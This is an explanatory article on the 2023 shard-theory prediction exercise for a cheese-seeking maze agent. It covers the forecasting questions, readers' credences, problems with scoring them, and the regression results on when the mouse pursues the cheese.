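# Recording Predictions Before the Maze-Agent Interpretability Results

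## What was the maze agent, and what did shard theory expect of it?

In early 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer tested shard theory, a view of how training gives an agent its goals, by studying a neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Each wrote down predictions as the work went on. On 1 March 2023, ten days before their main results came out, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. In it, they asked readers to publish forecasts too.

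### An agent with the wrong goal

The network came out of research on one way training can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error, collecting a numerical reward for the outcomes its designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what such agents do in situations unlike those of training. An agent may no longer act competently, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. They call the second case goal misgeneralization.

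Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same failure. They also found that scattering coins over the last 20% of the level during training fixed the problem, and the agents then collected coins anywhere in the level.

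Langosco and colleagues have a formal definition as well, and it bears on the later argument. Take a path τ that the agent follows, and compare two explanations of it. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the candidates, each with a prior weight η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The second treats the agent as a device, meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions, and averages over such rules to get p_dev(τ). A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt still exceeds p_dev on average. In a small grid world, where the sums are feasible, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got lost. The sums are infeasible for a large network, so the label for the maze agent is based on its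 observed behavior. The formula also explains each path by one reward function at a time, and shard theorists doubt that this is the right way to describe a trained network.

### The mazes and the network

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a later version of the maze task, credits Evan Hubinger with the idea of training an agent to reach an object that stays in one place, then moving the object. Langosco and colleagues built their version from Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates each level. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 tiles, and walls fill the rest of the 25×25 grid. The agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left, receives the whole maze from above as a 64×64-pixel colour image, and can move in four directions or stay put. Its only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. An episode also ends after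 500 steps, a limit that *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives for a related version of the game with a yellow line in place of the cheese.

In the main maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the resulting agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, placing the cheese for the n-th network on a random free tile in the top-right n×n region. Turner's team mostly studied the n = 5 network, called the maze network here, for which the cheese's position varied more in training (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It has no memory, so each move depends only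 on the current image.

Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method in which the network has two outputs: a policy head, which gives a probability for each action, and a value head, which estimates the future reward. PPO makes actions more probable when they lead to better results than estimated and less probable when they lead to worse ones. It also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 different mazes, and by the end the agent reliably reached the cheese.

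The mouse reliably reached the cheese in mazes where the cheese was at the top right. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for cheese and a mouse that heads for the top right take the same route most of the way and collect much the same reward, so good performance in training doesn't show which behavior the network has learned. The two behaviors differ when the cheese is elsewhere in the maze.

With a 5×5 region, a mouse that ran to the extreme corner tile and stayed there would miss most of the cheese, so the network must have learned something about cheese, if only for the last few steps. The open question was how far from the corner this learning would affect the mouse's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had already reported that as the region grows, agents get better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but they keep using location as a proxy until the region is quite large. Anyone who knew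 this result in 2023 therefore had some evidence about whether the 5×5 network would favour the corner.

### The decision square

The team's questions turn on one tile in each maze. The decision square is the tile where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two tiles, and there is never more than one decision square. Here is a made-up 9×9 maze, with # for wall, M for the mouse's start, C for the cheese, T for the top-right tile and D for the decision square:

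```
. # . # . # . # T
. # . # . # . # .
. . . # . # . . .
. # . # . # # # .
C # . # . . . . .
# # . # # # . # #
. # D . . . . # .
. # . # . # # # .
M . . # . . . . .
```

The mouse takes two steps right and two up to reach D. From there, going up leads to the cheese, 8 steps away, and going right leads to the corner, 12 steps away. The cheese is outside the top-right 5×5 region, so the network never trained on this kind of maze, and the turn at D shows whether the cheese or the corner pulls the mouse more strongly. If the cheese had been on the corridor to the right of D, the mouse would have reached it on the way to the corner. The maze would then have had no decision square, and we would have learned nothing from it.

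In this maze, D and C are only about 2.8 tiles apart in a straight line through the walls, but 8 tiles apart along the open path. Large mazes have many such gaps between the two distances, and the rival accounts of the network differ on which distance should matter.

### Shard theory and its rivals

Turner and Quintin Pope began the shard theory research programme in 2022. The LessWrong reference page *Shard Theory* defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks". When a computation pushes a network towards an action and reward follows, training strengthens that computation and makes it more likely to activate in similar situations. According to the theory, after millions of rounds of training the network has many such computations, each influencing its decisions in the kinds of situations where it previously led to reward.

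Shard theory suggests that the mouse learned at least two shards. One pushes it up and to the right, which led to reward in nearly every training maze. The other pushes it towards nearby cheese, which led to reward at the end of every successful episode. Nothing in training forces the two to merge into a single aim, and when cheese is in an unfamiliar place, the shard that the surroundings activate more strongly should determine where the mouse goes.

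A shard can be simple. In *ricraz's shortform*, a running thread of short posts on LessWrong, ricraz quotes the original statement of the theory as estimating that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that "a bacterium or a thermostat is an optimizer". ricraz objects that this overlooks the most useful part of the idea, a gradual scale from simple heuristics to real agents. Shards at the simple end of that scale are enough for a mouse in a maze. Their simplicity makes them hard to identify, though, since in early 2023 nobody had a procedure for listing a network's shards.

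Shard theory's picture of an agent is usually contrasted with an agent that has one goal. The introduction to Pope's 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP describes the contrast as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" against "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". On the one-goal account, the network has an internal objective, which alignment researchers call a mesa-objective, and plans a route to it. At D, the mouse in the example turns up if the objective is the cheese and right if it is the corner, and it does the equivalent in every other maze. The same network should not go for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, depending on the layout. Langosco and colleagues do not hold this view of their agents. Their claim is about behaviour, and they state that their work does not demonstrate that any network learned to run an internal search. A more elaborate single goal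 that gives some weight to both the cheese and the corner could also produce mixed behaviour, so the contrast between the two accounts is not sharp.

The other rival explanation starts from discounting. PPO values a reward less the later it comes, and Langosco and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.999 per step among their training settings. Suppose the policy tracks only discounted reward and, because training never separated the cheese from the corner, credits each with 10 points. From D, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.999⁸, about 9.92, and the corner 10 × 0.999¹², about 9.88, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Such a policy would go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, as shard theory leads one to expect, without having anything worth calling a shard.

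But it would count only steps and ignore the straight-line distance of 2.8 tiles, because the mouse cannot walk through walls. A cheese-seeking influence that fires when cheese is nearby in the image might well respond to the straight-line distance, even with a wall in the way. The relevant evidence would therefore be an effect of straight-line distance among mazes with the same walking distance. The questionnaire covers both distances, but whether the answers can separate the theories is a harder question than this sketch suggests.

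### What shard theorists had already predicted

Team Shard, a loose group of alignment researchers around a core of three that included Pope, planned to put predictions on record even before the maze project. In August 2022, it announced that it would write up shard theory, preregister its experimental predictions, and then test them with reinforcement-learning experiments. The group was training a CoinRun agent and planned to test whether the agent would value only coins, coins and a few of the things that had accompanied them in training, or coins and all of those things. Team Shard bet mostly on the last outcome and said that an agent that valued only coins would come close to falsifying the theory.

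This plan was flawed as a risky test because published evidence had already made unlikely the outcome that Team Shard had named as nearly fatal. A reader asked whether the middle option was just what Langosco and colleagues had already found, an agent that runs to the end of the level. Team Shard agreed, admitted that it had not properly considered that result, and said that it was switching to text adventure games. Another reader objected that people would expect models of this size to follow rough proxies whatever their view of machine learning, so observing this would provide little evidence about shard theory in particular.

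Turner's own early forecast is closer to the maze network. In *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) wrote that a theory is normally a falsifiable generalization, and that shard theory so far looked more like a language in which somebody might later state one. A commenter on the post partly agreed. This was apparently Turner, since the commenter mentions choosing the name "shard" together with "Quintin". The commenter allowed that "theory" may have been a mistake, since "We aren't at the 'precise predictions' phase yet", but still offered an informal prediction. The comment was written no earlier than 16 November 2022, the date of Anthis's post, and describes the maze agent as an imaginary case.

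The imaginary agent starts on the left of a maze, and in training the exit is somewhere in the right half. Turner predicts that the agent will learn something other than a single objective, such as finding the exit, that is active in every context. Its policy may have a "going right" component, which makes moves to the right more likely, and, if the exits were red, a "go to red thing" component. The agent might then navigate competently to the right when no red is in view and to a red square when it sees one.

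With red replaced by cheese and the right half by the top-right corner, this prediction closely describes the maze network. It deserves some credit as a forecast, but its only firm claim is that the policy will not be a plain search for the exit. It says the agent "may" have the two components, so a network with only one of them would not have refuted it. Langosco and colleagues had also already shown agents going right in CoinRun and to the corner in mazes. Turner's new claim, to which he gave no probability, was that one network would have both tendencies and that context would decide between them.

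### How to state and score a forecast

A forecast like Turner's can be graded because it gives a credence, a stated probability that a claim is true, such as 70% that the network has several context-dependent goals. One such forecast proves little, because claims given 70% should fail three times in ten. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true.

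Calibration alone does not reward knowledge. If half of a set of claims turn out true, someone who answers 50% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. The Brier score catches this. For a claim with two outcomes it is

(p − o)²

where p is the credence and o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A credence of 90% in something true scores 0.01, the same credence in something false scores 0.81, and 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Shading one's answer does not pay. If a forecaster really thinks the chance is q, the score to expect from answering p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and that is smallest at p = q.

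Where a question has several possible answers, the score adds up the squared gaps over all of them:

Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Say a reader gives 20% to a single objective, 50% to several contextual goals and 30% to something stranger, and the middle answer turns out right. The score is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.38. (With two outcomes this sum comes to twice the simpler formula, so one should not mix the two in a single table.)

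The team made a habit of recording forecasts before learning the results, which they called "booking" predictions. TurnTrout's first reason for the habit is hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, once a result is known, that one would have predicted it. He also told readers that "Preregistration is virtuous!", which stretches the term a little. In the sciences, preregistration means publicly fixing the hypotheses, and usually the analysis, before anyone sees the data. The team's bookings were each member's own notes, made at various points during the work. Readers did answer in public, but the team had already finished its first round of experiments, so the readers' forecasts were blind only to the extent that they hadn't heard the results.

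## What were people asked to predict, and what did they answer?

The maze project produced two sets of predictions, one from the team and one from readers. The team's predictions can show whether people who had thought a lot about shard theory expected the results, though outsiders could not check those predictions at the time. The readers' predictions are public, but the people who wrote the questions already knew many of the answers.

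### The invitation

Besides protection against hindsight bias, TurnTrout offered readers a chance to notice which results they could actually foresee and which surprised them. He especially invited predictions from anyone who might later want to say "I knew this would happen". To make people less afraid of being wrong in public, he wrote that nobody should think worse of a wrong prediction than of no prediction, and that any answer would earn "an increment of my respect".

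Turner also worried about selective publication. Researchers are less likely to share null results, so a reader who hears that results are coming can guess that the methods worked. He asked readers not to reason this way and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first hunches.

The promise removes one clue, but the questions themselves contain others. One question's example is a positive activation that represents where the agent is "trying" to go, so changing it changes where the agent goes. A reader could guess that somebody had tried this, and Mini and colleagues do report such an edit.

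Turner had tried to keep readers from guessing the findings from the questions, but he explained this only afterwards. When a reader asked for some missing statistics under the results post, he replied that the team did not have answers to all the prediction questions, and that he had included some of them "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found". This makes sense if the aim is to avoid spoilers, since a long list of specific possibilities makes the findings harder to guess than a short one. But nobody can score a forecast on a question that has no answer, and Turner did not say in that reply which questions were decoys. Decoys that the team already knew to be false would have hidden the findings about as well, and readers could have received some credit for doubting them.

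Readers were to copy the questions into a comment, fill in their answers and post them before reading anyone else's, noting anything they had already heard about the results. They could use a private Google document instead, but a later addition to the post strongly encourages public comments. A comment apparently written by one of the authors explains that this was added out of concern that private documents would make it harder to know what the community had predicted.

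As background, readers got a short list of facts about the mazes and the training, a diagram of the network and a link to the original paper. The list leaves out the discount factor, which is unfortunate because one of shard theory's rivals is based on discounting. One respondent could not find in the paper whether the reward was discounted and assumed that the mouse had some reason to hurry.

### Behaviour and model editing

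The first four questions were about behaviour and called for descriptions without probabilities. People were asked what the mouse would do when the cheese was outside the top-right region, and which features of the layout, such as the size of the maze, would strongly influence whether it went to the cheese. They were also asked how the algorithm might work, with the right-hand rule (following the wall on one's right) as an example, and whether there was anything else to note about how the network would generalize. Nearly all the later questions called for a probability.

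The first editing question is about making the mouse ignore cheese. Readers gave their credence that the team can change the network's activations, without retraining, so that in mazes with a decision square the mouse gets the cheese at least X% less often but reaches the top-right corner at most 25% less often. They gave a credence for X = 50, 70, 90 and 99. Both reductions are relative to the unedited mouse's rates. Suppose the unedited mouse reaches the cheese in 60% of these mazes and the corner in 40%. At X = 50, an edit succeeds if the mouse reaches the cheese in at most 30% of them and the corner in at least 30%. The corner condition rules out edits that only make the mouse worse at navigating.

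A footnote excludes "trivial" edits, such as copying in all of a layer's activations from an identical maze with the cheese at the top right. One respondent, who gave no numbers, thought this ruled out the interesting challenge of finding the smallest set of activations one must copy. Another skipped the question because the phrasing was confusing.

A second editing question is about retargeting, which means making the mouse head for a chosen place. In at least 75% of random mazes, can the team "easily" send the mouse to a range of destinations by hand-editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations, or is this not possible? The layer where Mini and colleagues made their main edits has 32,768 activations, so the four limits for that layer would be about 3, 33, 328 and 3,277 activations. But TurnTrout did not specify whether the percentage was of one layer or of the whole network.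 A respondent also asked what counts as one activation, since each channel has a separate value at every position in its grid.

Two more questions in this group are about fine-tuning, or training the network further. The first is whether the team will conclude that fine-tuning is more promising than editing for making the mouse more or less likely to go to the cheese. The second is whether the team can easily fine-tune the network into a "pure cheese-agent" using less than 10% of the original compute.

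### Probes, goals and the two heads

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations that researchers fit to read off some quantity. If the probe works, the information is present in a simple form, although the network may not be using it. The claim here is that probes about halfway through the network recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70% accuracy. It is unclear whether this means accuracy on each coordinate or on both together. A probe that gets each coordinate right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it would exceed 70% only if each coordinate is scored separately.

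For the central question for shard theory, people had to divide 100% credence among three answers: the network has a single mesa-objective that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder than both. They were also asked whether the team would conclude that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one that roughly pursues the cheese and one that roughly pursues the corner.

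Three further claims concern how easy the network is to interpret and alter. The first is that at least some influences on its decisions are stored in an obviously interpretable way. The second is that a "substantial number" of the channels after the first of its three main blocks are trivially interpretable. The third is that one can change where the mouse is trying to go without harming its general ability to solve mazes.

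The next group of questions compares the network's policy head with its value head. PPO uses the value head's estimates to train the policy head, so one might expect the mouse to favour moves to the tiles that its value head rates highest. If the left tile is rated 5 and the right tile 10, the heads agree when right is the policy head's most probable action. Readers had to estimate the probability that the heads agree at least 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 99.5% of the time. They did this for decision squares in mazes with the cheese anywhere, for all positions in such mazes, and for positions inside the top-right 5×5 corner of training mazes.

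### The appendix on distances

An optional appendix, which TurnTrout called "intense", covers only mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. It lists five distances, each in a straight-line and a walking version: cheese to decision square, cheese to top-right tile, decision square to top-right tile, cheese to 5×5 region, and decision square to 5×5 region. For each of the ten, readers gave the probability that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the distance is shorter, "controlling for the other factors on the list".

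For three of the ten, this condition cannot be met. The routes to the cheese (C) and the top-right tile (T) part at the decision square (D), and the mazes have no loops, so the only path from the cheese to the top-right tile runs through D. Therefore

steps(C, T) = steps(C, D) + steps(D, T)

In the 9×9 maze shown earlier, the equation is 20 = 8 + 12. Fixing two of these distances also fixes the third, so its separate effect can't be measured. The straight-line distances obey no such equation, so the questions about them make sense, though these distances are still substantially correlated. A low credence is also hard to interpret here, because the respondent might have expected either the opposite effect or no effect.

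For the last item in the appendix, readers gave the probability that any predictive power of walking distance from the decision square to the cheese comes only from longer walks offering more chances for a random wrong move. The policy chooses its moves at random, according to the probabilities it computes. If each step were right 98% of the time and a wrong step were final, the mouse would complete an 8-step walk 85% of the time and a 20-step walk 67% of the time, even if distance had no influence on which goal it pursued.

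### How would anyone have graded the answers?

The post gives no rule for deciding whether a claim is true, and many of the claims need one. It doesn't define what makes an edit "easy", a number of channels "substantial" or a sense of planning "reasonable". Claims that start with "we can" are also hard to disprove, because a team that fails to find an edit may not have looked hard enough. The post sets no deadline either, so somebody could find the edit a year later and reopen the question.

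The two "we will conclude" items make the authors the judges, so respondents had to predict the authors' opinions rather than facts about the network. The authors had finished their first phase of experiments, and Turner had co-founded the research programme under test. A reader who knew nothing about convolutional networks could have guessed that this team would find a cheese sub-policy and a corner sub-policy. One respondent answered both items with "conclude what you want%", which seems a fair complaint.

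TurnTrout did not choose a scoring rule. Anyone applying the Brier score afterwards would first have to decide how to treat blank answers and how to weight claims that imply other claims. For example, an edit that cuts cheese-seeking by 99% also cuts it by 90%, 70% and 50%. If each level counts as a separate forecast, one good or bad guess about editing counts four times, while the question about goals counts once.

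The wording of the retargeting question also varied between respondents. Three of the six people who answered it quoted it without the condition "in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes". One of the three said they used "an earlier template", so the team probably added the condition later. One respondent whose version included the condition thought 75% of mazes was far too demanding and gave a 75% chance that the edit was not possible. The six answers therefore address two different claims, and the one with the condition is harder to meet.

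### The credences

Seven people, labeled A to G here, posted probabilities in the thread. D wrote a free-form forecast, which is in a separate table below. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the person gave no number.

| Claim | A | B | C | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit cuts cheese-seeking by 50% | – | 92 | – | 85 | – | 90 |
| … by 70% | – | 85 | – | 80 | – | 80 |
| … by 90% | – | 70 | – | 66 | – | 50 |
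| … by 99% | – | 55 | – | 60 | – | 25 |
| Linear probes find the cheese | 60 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Team concludes: at least two sub-policies | 65 | refused | 70 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Team concludes: fine-tuning beats editing | – | refused | 60 | 70 | – | 95 |
| Cheap fine-tuning gives a pure cheese-agent | – | 0.001 | 30 | 85 | – | 80 |
| Retargeting with at most 0.01% of activations | 15 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
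| … at most 0.1% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 62 | 30 | 10 |
| … at most 1% | 22 | 80 | 25 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| … at most 10% | 25 | 90 | 35 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| … not possible | 75 | 7 | 15 | 20 | – | – |
| Single mesa-objective | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | – | 80 |
| Several contextual goals | 40 | "depends" | 60 | 20 | – | 15 |
| Something weirder | 50 | 99 | 30 | 70 | – | 5 |
| Some influences obviously interpretable | 65 | 99 or 15 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
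| Many trivially interpretable channels | 55 | 80 | 70 | 55 | – | 95 |
| Goals separable from maze skill | 25 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 80 |

Some of the widest gaps come from the wording. B gave a 0.001% chance that a small amount of fine-tuning would produce a pure cheese-agent, and E gave 85%. B reasoned that more training would only make the network's rules of thumb work in a wider range of mazes, and that one could always confuse the mouse by widening the range again, so the agent would never be *pure*. B also rated the claim about interpretable influences 99% likely if it covered the early layers' detection of the cheese, but 15% likely if it meant the inputs to the final linear layer. E thought that "substantial number" probably required too many channels, and put 80% on there being five.

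The five probabilities for the two sub-policies range from 60% to 85%. E gave 60%, but would have given 85% if "roughly" meant that the mouse pursues the cheese only when it is close to the top-right corner. So everyone who gave a number expected the team to report something like a cheese shard and a corner shard.

The same people were much less willing to say that the network really has several contextual goals. Only C put that answer above 50%. A put 50% on something weirder, explaining that models are "kinda cursed" and that the safe bet is always against people finding the clean structure. This third answer is a catch-all, so people who distrust neat explanations of neural networks tend to favor it, whatever they think of shard theory.

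G's two answers are hard to reconcile. G gave an 85% chance that the team would conclude there are at least two sub-policies, and an 80% chance that the network has a single mesa-objective. Together, these imply a chance of at least 85 + 80 − 100 = 65% that the team would report two or more sub-policies in a network with a single mesa-objective. Either G expected the team to be wrong, or G thought that one objective could be served by two sub-policies, which the definitions allow. The same calculation for E gives at least a 40% chance that the team would report two or more sub-policies in a network that does not have several contextual goals.

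### Thresholds read as bins

Only A, B and C posted numbers on how often the two heads agree. (E had put these on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts.) Each column gives the credence they wrote next to that threshold.

| Where | Who | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision squares | A | 30 | 45 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| | B | 98 | 95 | 85 | 65 | 45 |
| | C | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
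| All positions, cheese anywhere | A | 25 | 28 | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| | B | 98 | 95 | 80 | 45 | 25 |
| | C | 75 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Top-right 5×5, training mazes | A | 5 | 12 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| | B | 99.3 | 97 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| | C | 90 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

If the heads agree at least 50% of the time, they also agree at least 25% of the time. The credences therefore should not rise from left to right, but A's rise from 30 to 45 in the first row. Each of A's three rows also adds up to 100. A evidently read the thresholds as separate bins and divided the probability among them. Yet A had noticed the same ambiguity in the retargeting question and had explicitly chosen the cumulative reading there.

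One can repair A's answers by reading each number as the chance that the true rate lies between that threshold and the next. The credences become 100%, 70%, 25%, 5% and 1% for decision squares, 100%, 75%, 47%, 7% and 2% for all positions, and 100%, 95%, 83%, 33% and 3% for the training corner. This repair is a guess, since A may have meant each threshold as the round number nearest the true rate, but it makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose the heads agree 60% of the time at decision squares. On the claim "at least 25%", A's 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 as written, while the repaired 100% would get 0, though both probably express the same belief.

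C's numbers fall as they should, but the first row implies a 60% chance that the heads agree less than a quarter of the time at decision squares, a rate worse than picking one of four directions at random.

The last level of the retargeting question, "not possible", has a similar problem. A's and E's figures for it equal 100% minus their figures for the 10% level, so they took it to mean that no edit of up to 10% works. On that reading, C's figures leave half the probability unassigned. If C instead meant each figure as the probability of a separate range, the five should add up to 100%, but they add up to 105%.

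### Forecasts in people's own terms

Six of the seven also described what the mouse would do, and all six expected a pull towards the top right. They disagreed about when the cheese would win:

- A expected the mouse to turn aside for cheese within about five squares, and thought that straight-line distance mattered and walking distance did not.
- B expected a search that spreads out from the cheese and the mouse like a diffusing substance, and that fades faster when the cheese is below or to the left.
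- C and E thought that the main thing was how near the cheese was to the top right.
- G expected the mouse to reach the training region, set off for the cheese and then feel drawn back, ending up somewhere in between.

D predicted that the mouse's behavior would depend on the size of the maze. In very small mazes the mouse would take the shortest path to the cheese, and in very large ones it would go to the top right first and only then look for cheese. D expected a sudden change at some size in between, and then wrote five claims to go with this prediction.

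| D's claim | Credence (%) |
|---|---|
| Editing under 10% of activations or so can send the mouse anywhere in a very small maze | 80 |
| With cheese at the top left or bottom right of a very large maze, the mouse reaches it less than 33% of the time | 75 |
| The team will find no edit to under 10% of activations that raises this to 33% or more | 75 |
| With cheese at the bottom left of a very large maze, the mouse finds it quickly in 50% of cases | 55 |
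| Probes on at least one layer give the cheese's exact location with over 90% accuracy, at all maze sizes | 80 |

For the second and third claims, D also set a time limit equal to the average number of steps the mouse needs to reach cheese in the top-right corner. "Very large" is still vague, but once a size is chosen, anyone with the network could test the second claim in an afternoon. Most of the official questions were harder to check.

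E was the only one to post answers to the appendix. Its last item, on luck, got 40%.

| Shorter distance makes the mouse likelier to take the cheese | Straight line (%) | Walking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to decision square | 70 | 73 |
| Cheese to top-right tile | 90 | 92 |
| Decision square to top-right tile | 35 | 32 |
| Cheese to 5×5 region | 80 | 82 |
| Decision square to 5×5 region | 40 | 40 |

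E was most confident about the cheese's distance from the top right, and gave almost the same probabilities for straight-line and walking distance throughout. E's 70% for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still favours shard theory over the discounting account. The question controls for the other distances, so E was giving a 70% chance that straight-line distance matters even when walking distance is the same, which the discounting account gives no reason to expect.

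### What the respondents already knew

A had talked with the team about the results and warned of being "a bit spoiled", but tried to answer as if that had not happened. The conversation may still have influenced A's answers, which mention a possible "cheese channel", close to the name the team later used, and pick out straight-line distance. But A gave a 75% probability that retargeting was impossible, so A can't have heard much about that. E's earlier template suggests that E had some contact with the team before the post went up, or at least that a draft was circulating. D and E both wrote that they had not looked at anyone else's predictions.

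It also matters whether everyone answered before 11 March. D almost certainly did, because the reader who asked Turner for the missing statistics had already made a prediction that matches D's. G may not have. Mini and colleagues wrote on 11 March that "recent predictors expected" the network not to have learned a single goal, which is true of A, B, C and E but not of G, who gave a single objective 80%. Perhaps G had not yet answered, or the remark was only about the majority. G had also been studying a network trained on Heist, another Procgen game, and reported that some of the listed predictions matched the findings from that work. Even if G answered late, G had probably not read the maze results, since someone who had would hardly have put 80% on a single objective.

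## What did the maze experiments find?

Mini and colleagues published the main results in two versions under the same title, first as a LessWrong post on 11 March 2023 and then in October 2023 as a paper that redid the statistics and added new measurements. Together, the two versions explain fairly well when the mouse goes for the cheese and how editing activations changes this, but they leave a good part of the questionnaire unanswered.

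### Where the mouse goes

The mouse reaches the cheese more often than not, even when the cheese is outside the training region. In the March data, it reached the cheese in 69.1% of mazes with a decision square. It would rarely miss the cheese in such mazes if that were its only goal, and if it were only heading for the corner, it would reach the cheese only after a wrong turn.

Some of the other runs end at neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In the maze with seed 0 (a seed is the number from which the program generates a maze), the mouse tends to settle in a dead end well below the top-right corner. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so it dismissed such cases as exceptions and noticed this mistake only shortly before publishing. In the March post, Mini and colleagues still think the mouse has some kind of top-right goal, but they say its goals are richer than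 a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right".

The mouse's moves are partly random, so a single run is unreliable evidence of its policy. Mini drew vector fields, which show the policy for a whole maze at once. For every open tile, he ran the network with the mouse on that tile and drew one arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up and 0.07 to down, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. The vector fields show that the cheese sometimes attracts the mouse only from very close by. In one maze, a mouse only three tiles north of the cheese heads for the top-right corner.

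### Which mazes lead to the cheese?

After watching videos of the mouse, the team suspected that three things mattered: how close the decision square is to the cheese, how close it is to the top-right tile, and how close the cheese is to the top-right tile. Grietzer tested this with a logistic regression, which models the probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

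The x's are distances, and the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients b. A negative coefficient means that a longer distance makes the agent less likely to get the cheese. Grietzer used a version of the procedure that penalizes large coefficients, which pushes useless ones towards zero. He fitted it to runs from 8,000 random mazes and checked it on 2,000 others.

The analysis began with eleven factors: the ten distances in the questionnaire's appendix and a measure of where the cheese lies in the image. Four of the distances predicted the outcome as well as all eleven factors did. A regression on those four was correct for 83.3% of the held-out mazes. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been correct for 69.1%, so the regression removed a bit under half of the errors.

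The October analysis started from 10,000 new mazes and excluded any that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. Always guessing "cheese" was right for 71.4% of these, and a regression on three distances was right for 82.4%.

| Distance | March coefficient | October coefficient | Accuracy when used alone, October (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right tile, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 | 77.3 |
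| Decision square to cheese, walking | −1.084 | −0.577 | 75.4 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 | 76.1 |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, straight line | +1.326 | dropped | 70.8 |

The team must have rescaled the distances before fitting the October regression, probably so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the coefficients were per tile, then with the intercept b₀ of 1.355, the log-odds would be about −11 when all three distances were 5 tiles, and the mouse would almost never get the cheese. If the distances were rescaled this way, the mouse has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three are average. The chance falls to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation further from the top-right tile, or to 70% if it is instead one standard deviation further in a straight line from the decision square.

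The cheese's distance from the top right is the strongest factor. Without it, the October regression's accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the top right, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. The team also posted plots under the March post showing how often the mouse found the cheese at each offset from the corner. The success rate is perfect in the training region and falls outside it, though not linearly.

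Mini and colleagues infer from the regression that the network has "multiple, context-dependent goals", since features of the maze predict which one it will pursue. That predictability is good evidence that the mouse does not choose between the cheese and the corner by chance, but weaker evidence that the mouse lacks a single, more complicated goal.

### Distances that rise and fall together

One reader of the March post warned that even the signs of such coefficients can mislead when the predictors are correlated. If two distances nearly always rise together, many pairs of coefficients fit the data about equally well, because too much weight on one distance can be offset by the weight on the other. A small change in the sample can then turn a positive coefficient negative.

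A standard measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. The walking and straight-line distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which alone gives a factor of about 4.7. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right tile and to the 5×5 region are nearly identical, so their factors are about 108.

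In April, the team therefore redid the analysis, and the October paper reports the fuller version. Six of the eleven factors, each used alone, gave better predictions than always guessing "cheese". The team put these six into one regression and refitted it on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the coefficients for the first three distances in the table above kept the same sign in every refit. (The paper prints the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese as +0.523 in this regression, which looks like a misprint because, according to the text, its sign never flipped.) The six-factor regression was right 84.1% of the time, so dropping the other three factors lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

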